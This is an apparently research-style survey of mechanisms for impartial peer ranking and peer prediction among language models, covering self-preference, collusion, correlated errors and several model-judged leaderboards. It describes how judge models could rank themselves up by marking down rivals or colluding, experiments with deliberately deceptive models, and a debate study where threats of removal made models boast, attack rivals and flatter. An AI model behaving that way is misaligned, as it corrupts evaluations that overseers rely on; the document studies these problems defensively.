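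This matters less for a large conference. Xu and colleagues proved that the merging step is unlikely to move any paper far from its true position if the true ranking is unrelated to the conflicts. Their limit on the error grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of papers. With twelve models, though, the limit exceeds the length of the whole ranking. The assumption that the ranking is unrelated to the conflicts is also doubtful for AI, because one developer's models may all be stronger than another's.

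Letting every model judge all the others would avoid the split, but it leads to a different impossibility. Suppose every judge ranks all the candidates, including its relatives, and the rule must put X above Y whenever all the judges do. Xu and colleagues proved that at least one judge can then affect the rank of every candidate.

### Friends, enemies and neutral judges

A more flexible approach is to let each candidate have its own set of neutral judges. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) assumes that any two agents are friends, enemies or neutral towards each other. Each agent most wants to win. If it can't, it wants its friends to win and its enemies to lose, whether or not they deserve it. The agents all know which of them deserve to win, but the organiser doesn't.

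The aim is a rule under which honesty is always a best choice and a deserving agent always wins if there is one. When the organiser knows who is neutral towards whom, one such rule works like this:

1. Each agent names all the agents it considers deserving.
2. Agent i passes only if every judge neutral towards i approves of it. Otherwise its chance of winning is 0.
3. If i passes, count the agents, including i, whom all the judges neutral towards both i and that agent approve of.
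4. If the count is z, agent i wins with probability 1/z.

Agent i's chance of being selected depends only on the reports of judges who are neutral towards it, not on its own report or those of its friends and enemies.

This rule always chooses a deserving agent only if every two agents share at least one neutral judge. The condition holds for three families of two models each: A1 and A2, B1 and B2, and C1 and C2. Suppose relatives are friends, all other pairs are neutral, and only A1 and B1 deserve to win. All four judges from the other families approve of A1. The C models are neutral towards both A1 and B1, and approve of both. A1 and B1 therefore each have a count of 2, and each wins half the time.

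If A2 falsely rejects B1, B1's chance of winning drops to 0. A1's chance stays at 1/2 because the rule ignores A2 when calculating it, and the other half of the time nobody wins. A2 has harmed a rival without helping its own family. Bloch and colleagues assume that a neutral judge has no motive to do this, but a judge biased against B's style might do it.

With only two lineages, A1 and B1 have no neutral judge in common, so the condition fails. Bloch and colleagues proved a more general result for four or more agents, where a friend's friend is a friend, an enemy's enemy is a friend, and a friend's enemy is an enemy. A suitable rule exists only if all the agents are friends, or if they form at least three groups with no friendship or hostility between them. This agrees with the argument about two lineages, but two hostile lineages count as one group, so they need at least two neutral lineages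 alongside them.

AI developers may all be rivals, and their models might then be hostile to every other lineage. Bloch and colleagues have another rule that relies on hostile judges. It sets one agent aside to receive whatever chance of selection the other agents don't. Each candidate is judged only by enemies of both that candidate and the agent set aside. A judge can then only shift chance from one enemy to another, which it has no reason to do. The rule's condition holds if there are at least four lineages, all hostile to one another.

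#### When judges make mistakes

The assumption that all agents know who deserves to win is the hardest to defend for AI judges. Under the rule for neutral judges, a single mistaken rejection eliminates a candidate. If four neutral judges are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a deserving model passes 66% of the time. With eight judges, it passes 43% of the time. An organiser could require a majority instead of unanimous approval, but would need a new proof that the candidates' chances of winning never add up to more than 1.

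### When the organiser does not know who is related

Both methods require the organiser to know the relationships between agents. Bloch and colleagues proved that if the organiser must rely on the agents to report these relationships, no rule for four or more agents can guarantee both honesty and a deserving winner.

Four agents are enough to show why. Consider two possible situations, in which all pairs not mentioned are neutral:

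- **Situation 1:** only agent 1 deserves to win, and agents 1 and 2 are enemies.
- **Situation 2:** only agent 4 deserves to win, and agents 3 and 4 are enemies.

If everyone describes situation 1, agent 1 must win. If agents 1 and 2 switch to describing situation 2, agent 1 still wins, because agent 1 cannot change its own chance of winning and agent 2 cannot lower it. Otherwise, agent 2 could gain by lying about an enemy.

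If everyone describes situation 2, agent 4 must win. If agents 3 and 4 then switch to describing situation 1, agent 4 still wins by the same reasoning. But in both cases the organiser receives the same four reports, with agents 1 and 2 describing situation 2 and agents 3 and 4 describing situation 1. The rule would therefore have to select both agent 1 and agent 4, which it cannot do.

Some honest rules remain, but they give up accuracy or fairness. One draws two candidates at random and lets the other agents vote between them. If, on average, half of twelve agents deserve to win, a lottery picks a deserving one 50% of the time. The vote raises this to 58–75% if friendships and hostilities follow the pattern described above.

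Another rule draws one agent at random and lets it choose a deserving agent from the rest of its lineage. With three lineages of four agents each, the drawn agent has three candidates, and at least one of them deserves to win 87.5% of the time. This rule makes use of favouritism, but each lineage wins in proportion to its size, so a developer can improve its chances by entering more copies.

### Where one lineage ends and another begins

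The impossibility result does not apply if the organiser can establish the relationships without asking the agents. Some relationships between AI models are public, such as a shared developer or base model, but their training data often is not.

The effect of shared training data also has no clear boundary. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues studied models trained on a judge's own answers or a related model's answers. They measured how far the win rate that judge gave such a model exceeded the average win rate from two judges, as a percentage of that average.

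| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Excess win rate |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One developed from the other | 19.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A shared brand name can therefore matter less than training on another company's outputs. Li and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the judge's answers and text from other sources, and found that the bias grew with the share of the judge's answers. An organiser who must decide whether two models are related has no natural cutoff.

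The measure can also miss a bias that two judges share. It was close to zero when Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.3. Either those judges were fair to each other's copies, or their preferences were so similar that both favoured the same answers.

Lineages overlap when a model is trained on the outputs of several families. Suppose a model M learned from two otherwise unrelated families, A and B. A conflict graph joins A, B and M into one part, so models from A and B can no longer judge each other. Removing M only as a judge does not help, because judges from A and B still have a conflict over M as a candidate, so M would have to leave the contest altogether.

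The rule for neutral judges handles this case better. Models from A and B can still judge each other, and any two candidates still share a neutral judge. But adding a second model, N, that learned from C and D breaks the condition, because every family is then related to M or N and no judge is neutral towards both.

When the condition fails, honesty remains a best choice, but the rule may select a model that doesn't deserve to win. A candidate with no neutral judges passes automatically, because no judge is left to reject it. In a three-agent example from Bloch and colleagues, such a candidate wins a third of the time although it doesn't deserve to. A developer could exploit this by training a model on the outputs of every other family. To prevent this, the organiser would have to require a minimum number of neutral judges for each candidate.

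An organiser could try to measure relationships before the contest, using separate questions. The corrected lift would be one clue, and how predictable each candidate's answers are to each judge would be another. The lift is relative, so a negative figure does not prove hostility. The organiser would have to finalise the list of relationships before collecting any reports, as with predictions and score corrections.

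## Rewarding honest reports instead of only removing the motive to lie

Impartiality removes an agent's selfish reason to lie but gives it no reason to report carefully. Olckers and Walsh point out that the resulting indifference can let bad outcomes persist. An impartial rule may select an agent whom nobody would honestly nominate, and no voter gains by switching to an honest ballot.

An organiser can reward good reports, but usually doesn't know which reports are right. Peer prediction avoids this problem by rewarding each report for how well it helps predict other agents' reports. Fischer and Klimm remark that an organiser could in principle combine peer prediction with impartial selection to give agents a positive reason to evaluate one another truthfully. They leave the exact properties of the combination to later research.

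### How a report earns its score

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The organiser picks one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. An outside model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact text, once after reading the source and once without it.
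4. The source earns the difference between the two log-probabilities.
5. The organiser repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert.

If A_s is the source's answer and A_t the target's, the source's total score is the sum, over all targets t and experts j, of

log P_j(A_t given A_s) − log P_j(A_t).

The prompt also shows the expert three earlier questions with the same participants' answers, so it can learn how they tend to respond. The texts include the participants' reasoning and are typically 300–1,000 words long.

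The same formula can score reports about peers. Suppose two models, the source and the target, each say which of two answers is better. Each answer is equally likely to be better, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their honest verdicts agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Before seeing the source's verdict, an expert who knows these figures gives the target's verdict a probability of 0.5. After seeing it, the expert gives a probability of 0.68 that the target's verdict is the same and 0.32 that it is the opposite. The source therefore earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the verdicts match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if they don't.

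| Source's verdict | Chance of a match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68% | 0.07 |
| Random, or always the same | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.21 |

In longer answers, the source can score well without agreeing with the target. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

### What the theorems require

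The first theorem of Qiu and colleagues assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. It also assumes that they care only about their scores, and that experts score higher for accurate probabilities. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score.

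This guarantee is weaker than impartiality, which holds whatever the other agents do. It also doesn't ensure that reports are correct, since a model can honestly report that it prefers the worse answer.

Their second theorem allows agents to hold different beliefs, provided these are independent draws from one population. Let I₀ be the most that one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and L₀ the most that two agents' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. With |A| possible answers, the theorem requires at least

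16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

participants and the same number of experts. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by being the only one to lie.

With I₀ = L₀ = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Even then, the permitted gain of 0.1 is larger than the 0.07 gained by reporting honestly in the example. For a panel of twelve models, the case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

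### Weak experts and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the known answers only to check their results. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

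In another test, some copies of a model answered honestly while others followed instructions to write convincing falsehoods. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its prediction more.

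Larger experts could do much worse. The table shows how closely scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
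| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because correctness is a yes-or-no measure. That does not explain the negative correlations, where correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend using a small set of tasks with known answers to choose the expert, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

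The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. Across sets of questions, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Such scores may therefore be unreliable when peer panels judge style or helpfulness, where there is often no single right answer.

### Repeating one model instead of comparing peers

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, replaces the other agents with repeated runs of the same model. The idea grew out of *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, which Robertson wrote with Sanmi Koyejo. One version works as follows:

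1. Draw a task at random, run the model on it and record its report.
2. Run the model on the same task again until it gives a matching report, and call the number of runs a.
3. Run it on newly drawn tasks, one run each, until it gives a matching report, and call the number of runs b.
4. Pay H(b − 1) − H(a − 1), where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and H(0) = 0.

A second agent, the critic, decides which reports count as matching. It might, for example, ignore differences in wording.

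If the first repeat matches (a = 1) and the fourth new task produces a match (b = 4), the reward is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. The reward is larger when the model's report is typical for this task but rare for others. If the model gives the same report for every task, the reward is zero.

Robertson gave a computer-checked proof that the average reward equals the mutual information between the task and the report, which measures how much the report reveals about the task. If the model in the earlier example makes its errors at random on each run, its average reward for honest verdicts is 0.19. Comparison with a peer gave only 0.07, because the peer's own errors weaken the relationship between the two reports.

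The model and the critic receive the same reward. It is highest on average when the model reports truthfully and the critic keeps every distinction that matters for the task, so neither gains by doing otherwise. The runs must be independent, and the model must behave the same way in all of them. The number of runs has no upper limit, but it averages at most five when there are two possible verdicts.

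The method removes the risk of peers coordinating, but it still rewards consistency, not accuracy. If the model made the same mistakes on every run, it would earn 0.69 instead of 0.19. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would also earn 0.69 if each answer was equally likely to be longer. A model that always reported the opposite of its belief would earn as much as an honest one. The theorem shows that distorting a judgment cannot raise the payment, but it assumes that the model's way of judging is fixed.

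### When models agree because they err alike

Peer prediction has a similar weakness. If both judges in the earlier example ignored quality and always chose the longer answer, they would always agree. An expert who had learned this pattern would predict the target's verdict with certainty, and the source would earn ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, about ten times the honest score.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no reward scheme based only on agents' reports, without advance knowledge of how the underlying signals behave, can rule out agents reporting an easier signal instead of the intended one. Suppose agents can judge essays by quality or by grammar, which produce different patterns of reports. The scheme must pay at least as much for one pattern as for the other, and in some setting grammar produces the pattern that pays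 at least as well. If judging quality takes more effort, every agent in that setting is better off judging grammar. The first theorem of Qiu and colleagues avoids this case because it assumes each participant has only one private answer to report.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers under peer prediction soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than honest ones. Workers with no incentive to be truthful told the truth more often than those under peer prediction.

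#### How often models share errors

Language models can share errors without coordinating. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models.

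Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Verdicts read from the models' internal activations had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, using a pair from different families instead of the same family would lower the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. In the data, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Family preference gives related judges another reason to agree when they assess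 one of their relatives.

Qiu and colleagues considered the objection that their method only rewards similarity to an honest majority. They tested three honest and three deceptive models from three families. Peer prediction still distinguished honest from deceptive answers, and weak experts again did well. This answers the objection for deliberate lies, but not for errors that honest models share.

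Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones if there are enough of them. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened when at least two copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

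#### Agreement as a training reward

Related training experiments show when agreement can substitute for correct answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a model on the solutions it produced that matched the consensus of other models raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 4.5 points. The gain was 1.5 points when using the model's own majority answer and 5.5 points when using the correct answers. Each figure comes from a single training run. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that majority votes can work because errors specific to individual questions cancel out over a large batch, although shared misconceptions do not.

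*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies a model that is repeatedly rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The model's reasoning improves at first, but its accuracy eventually falls while the reward approaches its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. Peer prediction and Robertson's payment would not reward that constant answer, because it carries no information. But they could still reward a shared error that varies from task to task, such as a preference for long answers.

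#### Paying for what others miss, and spot checks

One response is to give larger rewards for information that is harder to obtain. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, while experts know that it is Maine and that most people will say Florida. Under their method, agents report their own answer and the answers they expect from less informed agents, and they earn a larger reward for knowledge that only experts have. The method assumes that experts can predict the common mistake, but a judge that shares the panel's bias may not recognise it as a mistake. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes an approach of this kind as a partial solution.

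Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. With probability p, the organiser compares a report with a trusted one and rewards agreement. Otherwise the agent receives a fixed payment. Careful judging then pays if

p × (average reward for a careful report − average reward for a careless one) > cost of being careful.

If taking care raises an agent's reward by 0.5 when the organiser checks, and the effort is equivalent to losing 0.05, checking slightly more than 10% of reports is enough to make honesty the agent's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues also found that adding peer prediction to spot checks does not reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium. It can increase that number, because the reward must be large enough to draw agents away from a shortcut they all use.

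An organiser could give AI judges some questions with known answers, mixed in with the rest, as long as the judges cannot tell which ones they are. These questions must also resemble the real task, because a judge may be accurate about mathematics but biased about style.

### Keeping the reward separate from the selection

Suppose an agent values being selected at v and each point of its report score at b. Its expected payoff is

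v × P(selected) + b × expected report score.

Under an impartial rule, the agent's report cannot change the first term, so any positive b is enough to make honesty worthwhile, provided honesty earns the highest report score. Under a rule that is not impartial, b must be large enough to outweigh what the agent could gain by marking down a rival. The two methods therefore work well together, because under an impartial rule even a small reward gives the agent a reason to report carefully.

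Rewarding honest reports works only if the reward has no effect on the agent's own selection. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope Time Without Tears*, proposed the opposite, moving good reviewers' own applications up the list. According to *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013), perfect agreement with the other reviewers moved an application up about two places in the research-grant version. Naghizadeh and Liu see an advantage in this kind of reward, because the organiser knows that every applicant wants a grant but not how much each would value something else. In their analysis, the bonus deterred a reviewer from reversing an honest ranking but could not stop even two applicants from colluding.

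*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) suggests auctioning review slots to authors and using the revenue to pay reviewers according to the quality of their reviews. If reviewers could spend this money on bids for their own later papers, their reviews would again affect their own chances. Paying them in a separate currency that they can't use for bids avoids this conflict.

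For AI models, the natural way to reward an honest report is through training. The developer must not use the report's score to rank the candidates or break ties, and must finish the selection before training any candidate on that score, because otherwise a report could change the candidate itself. If the trained models compete again, their earlier reports can still influence the result, as with predictions drawn from past rounds.

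The peer-prediction score is also unsuitable for choosing the winner under an impartial rule, because a participant's answer affects its own score and, when it serves as the target, its rivals' scores. Qiu and colleagues use the score to rank models, which makes sense when the aim is to evaluate the models' answers. An organiser who wants impartial selection would have to choose the winner from the nominations and use the score only as a reward.

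Unlike impartiality, a reward can also discourage an agent from helping its relatives. In the five-agent example, D could raise C's chance of winning by 23 percentage points with a dishonest vote. Suppose lying lowers D's average report score by 0.27, as in the example with two judges. D then does better by voting honestly if 0.27 × b is greater than 0.23 times the value D places on C's victory. But if the other judges belong to the same family and share D's preference, the dishonest vote may earn the higher score.

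## Peer ranking and debate among models

Researchers have built several systems in which language models rank one another's answers. In all four described here, a model can change its own rank through what it reports about the others, even in the two that discard self-votes.

### How well peer scores track accuracy

Margalit and colleagues built Agents-as-Peers, a leaderboard of twelve models. Each model wrote 35 of the 420 questions, which covered factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative writing and practical tasks. The other eleven models scored each answer, which produced 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments for the main ranking. The judges saw the answers in random order and without model names.

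To test whether peer scores measure quality, the researchers repeated the procedure on questions with known answers. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with their peer scores but only 0.538 with the scores they gave themselves. On 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873, although most models were so accurate that they differed little.

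The evidence for open-ended questions is weaker. One of the researchers rated 540 answers to the models' own questions by hand, and these ratings correlated with the peer scores at 0.52. The difference is partly because this check compares single answers, while the other two compare averages over hundreds of answers.

The final order also depends on how the organiser combines the scores. Correcting for strict and lenient judges moved no model by more than two places. Elo ratings, which treat each pair of scores as a match with a winner and a loser, changed the order more, giving a rank correlation of 0.755 with the original ranking.

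Margalit and colleagues state that leaving out self-ratings "does not guarantee impartial selection". They recommend partition mechanisms or peer prediction if developers start training or prompting models to climb such leaderboards.

A model in this system can also influence its rank through the questions it writes. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 points lower. The effect on the ranking is small because a model's own questions make up only a twelfth of the total, so an advantage of 0.41 points on them adds about 0.03 to the overall score. Even if a model's own questions didn't count toward its score, it could still improve its rank by writing questions that lower its rivals' scores.

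### Self-votes in a consensus ranking

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank all the answers, including their own. The researchers used the Kemeny–Young method to find the ranking that differs from the judges' rankings on as few pairs as possible. They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Question set | Correlation of peer ranking with human votes | Correlation of accuracy ranking with human votes |
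|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Chinese exam questions (CEval) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Creative writing | 0.91 | No answer key |

With only six models, a single swap can change these correlations considerably. They also measure agreement with popular taste, which depends on more than correct answers. The peer ranking nevertheless did well on creative writing, which has no answer key.

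This system counts self-votes by default. To test their effect, the researchers calculated the rankings with and without them. Before aggregation, the models' bias toward themselves was plain. On a set of general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.0 on average, while the other models ranked it 3.9. After Kemeny–Young aggregation, self-votes changed a model's average place by at most 0.31 on three question sets, and the researchers conclude that aggregation greatly reduces the bias.

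A shift of this size can still change which model ranks first. On the mathematics set that the researchers had GPT-4 write, the newest GPT-4o version scored 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.37 when self-votes counted (lower is better). Without self-votes, Claude led with 2.33 to GPT-4o's 2.51.

The judges did not see any names, but hiding names is a weak safeguard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own answer to medical questions with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge favoured itself, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

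Kemeny–Young is not impartial even without self-votes. Suppose models A, B and C each rank only the other two. C puts A above B, and B puts C above A. If A honestly puts C above B, only the ranking C, A, B fits all three reports. If A instead puts B above C, the reports form a cycle and three rankings tie for best fit, including A, B, C, so a tie-break can now put A first. *LLMs Judge Themselves* treats the models' preferences as fixed and leaves incentives to misreport to later work.

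### Weights that depend on earlier reports

Some systems give more weight to judges that have done well before. In *Fortytwo* (2025), Larin, Naumenko and colleagues describe a network in which many operators each run a model, called a node, and earn rewards for useful work. It answers a question as follows:

1. Every node submits an answer.
2. Each node compares random pairs of the other nodes' answers and explains each choice in 50 to 100 tokens.
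3. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer i a strength π_i, chosen so that the probability of i beating j, π_i/(π_i + π_j), fits the comparisons as well as possible.
4. Comparisons from nodes with a better reputation count more, and the strongest answer wins.

Larin and colleagues tested a network of 35 nodes running three open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The network answered about 170 questions correctly (85.90%), compared with about 136 (68.69%) for a majority vote among the same models.

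The network checks digital signatures to stop nodes from judging their own answers. But a node can still mark down a rival, and its operator has a financial reason to want this. Nodes that run the same model can also judge one another, and nearly half the nodes ran GPT-OSS 120B.

Reputation also gives a node a slower way to improve its own ranking by judging others. A node's reputation rises when its answers win and when its comparisons agree with the final ranking. Its later comparisons then carry more weight, including those that hurt its rivals. This also rewards guessing the consensus, as did the bonus for astronomers who agreed with the other reviewers. In a test on GPQA Diamond, removing the reputation weights lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, while removing the written explanations lowered it by 5.3. An organiser could therefore give all judges equal weight with little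 loss of accuracy, which would prevent nodes from gaining influence this way.

To deter collusion, Larin and colleagues propose reducing the weight of a node that supports another unusually often. In a network of 35, a node that ranked at random would put any given rival in the top half about 51% of the time. The penalty typically starts at 1.2 times this rate, or 62%. An honest judge may put a very strong rival in the top half 90% of the time. With the lowest typical penalty setting, this judge's weight would fall by

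1 − e^(−10 × (0.90 − 0.62)) ≈ 94%.

The test therefore cannot distinguish collusion from deserved support.

*AutoBench* (2025), by Loi, Muià and colleagues, is even less impartial. Twelve open-weight models write questions, answer them and score all the answers, including their own, and the self-scores count. Each judge's weight is its average score so far divided by the sum of all the models' averages. If all weights are equal, a model that raises its self-score by one point adds a twelfth of a point to its total and gains weight as a judge in the next round.

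The ranking was still informative. Its rank correlation was 0.78 with the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 0.63 with GPQA, compared with 0.61 and 0.59 when a single model did all the judging. Nothing suggests that these models exploited the rule. Loi and colleagues warn of a different danger, an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce shared weaknesses.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates judges' reliability and candidates' quality from the same comparisons, which improves agreement with human preferences. But if the judges are also candidates, each report can change how much weight every other judge gets, which gives a strategic model another way to manipulate the ranking.

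| System | Self-votes | How it combines reports | Weight of each judge | Can a report change its author's place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues | Collected but left out | Average score | Equal | Yes, through rivals' scores |
| *LLMs Judge Themselves* | Counted by default | Kemeny–Young | Equal | Yes, directly and through rivals' ranks |
| Larin and colleagues | Not allowed | Bradley–Terry | Depends on past wins and agreement | Yes, through rivals' scores and later weights |
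| Loi and colleagues | Counted | Weighted average | Depends on own past scores | Yes, directly, through rivals' scores and through later weights |

### What impartiality would cost a group of twelve

An organiser could make Agents-as-Peers impartial with a partition rule. If the organiser splits twelve models into two groups of six and each group judges only the other, each model has six judges instead of eleven, so its average score is less precise.

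Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The random error in the average of n judges is then

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

Going from eleven judges to six multiplies this error by

√(11(1 + 5ρ) / (6(1 + 10ρ))).

If the judges err independently, ρ is 0 and the factor is √(11/6), or about 1.35. Language models' errors are correlated, however, and two studies measured how strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better of two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per question.

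Both studies also express the loss as an effective number of judges. A panel of n judges with correlation ρ is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The table applies the measured correlations to panels of eleven and six judges.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Growth in random error | Effective judges out of eleven | Effective judges out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1.35 | 11 | 6 |
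| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 1.10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Six leading commercial models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

These figures are rough because both studies measured whether verdicts were right or wrong, not scores from 1 to 10. The judges in Agents-as-Peers had an average correlation of 0.609 with one another, but this number cannot be used as ρ because it includes their agreement about real differences in quality. The factor also applies only to the judges' errors. The choice of questions adds further random error to a ranking, and splitting the judges does not change that.

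Losing five judges does little harm because they mostly repeat the mistakes of the other six. Such overlap also makes the panel itself less useful. On one dataset, Kohli's nine judges together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Which models the organiser puts in a group can matter as much as the group's size. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07, which is a reason to put both kinds of model in each group. But judges that are more independent of one another do not always give better verdicts. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of only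 GPT, Claude and Grok models was right 93.3% of the time.

#### The cost of keeping the groups apart

Splitting the models into two groups that score each other reduces precision, but the main drawback is that the organiser must decide in advance how many places each group gets. If the organiser merged the two groups' scores into one ranking, a model could move up by giving low scores to the whole other group.

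Suppose models are split randomly into two groups and two advance from each. Even with perfect judges, the best four models all advance only 45% of the time, because each group must contain exactly two of them. On average, 3.4 of the best four advance. If only one model can advance and a coin toss decides which group it comes from, the best model wins half the time.

Exact Dollar Partition does not help here, because its quotas are fixed when there are two groups. Three groups of four would allow the quotas to vary and leave each model with eight judges. The random error would grow by a factor of 1.17 with independent judges, and by no more than 1.05 at the correlations in the table. PeerNomination would keep all eleven judges, but the number of winners would vary.

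### Debates with an outside judge

When debaters vote on the best answer, each can help itself by voting against its strongest rival. The usual remedy is to let a model outside the debate judge the answers. Since the debaters have no vote and the judge cannot win, no model can use a vote to help itself win.

An outside judge makes the vote impartial, but the debaters can still influence the judge by criticising one another. If such criticism counts as a report, an ordinary debate is never impartial, because A's attack on B may make A win. Debate depends on this influence, since the judge is supposed to learn from the criticism.

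A judge that is not itself being ranked may also favour models from its own family. If judges behave in debates as they did in the study by Awuni and colleagues, a debater whose sole judge is from its family would gain the full family lift of 0.067, rather than the fraction it would gain from a mixed panel.

The debaters' arguments may do little to correct such a preference. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested judges on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas. The judges kept their initial position regardless of which models debated, and larger debaters moved them no more than smaller ones did. A debater that shares the judge's view has an advantage on such questions, and a related model is more likely to share it.

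### Debating for survival

High stakes can change how models argue and vote. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told debating models that only one of them could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In the same prompt, they told the models that completing the task came first. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 wrote persuasive essays, drafted research proposals and answered difficult search questions.

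The researchers compared an ordinary debate with three versions of the survival contest. The first had no feedback. In the second, a fair outside judge scored every proposal after each round and gave advice. In the third, the debaters voted on whose proposal was worst, and the loser had to leave. A language model rated all contributions for boasting, inflammatory tone, attacks on rivals and flattery. The over-competition score is the average of these four ratings.

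| Setting | Essays: factual accuracy | Essays: over-competition | Proposals: factual accuracy | Proposals: over-competition | Search: correct answers | Search: over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 24% | 0.07 |
| Survival prompt | 0.26 | 1.18 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% | 0.19 |
| Survival prompt, outside judge | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.08 |
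| Survival prompt, peer vote | – | 0.70 | – | 0.59 | – | – |

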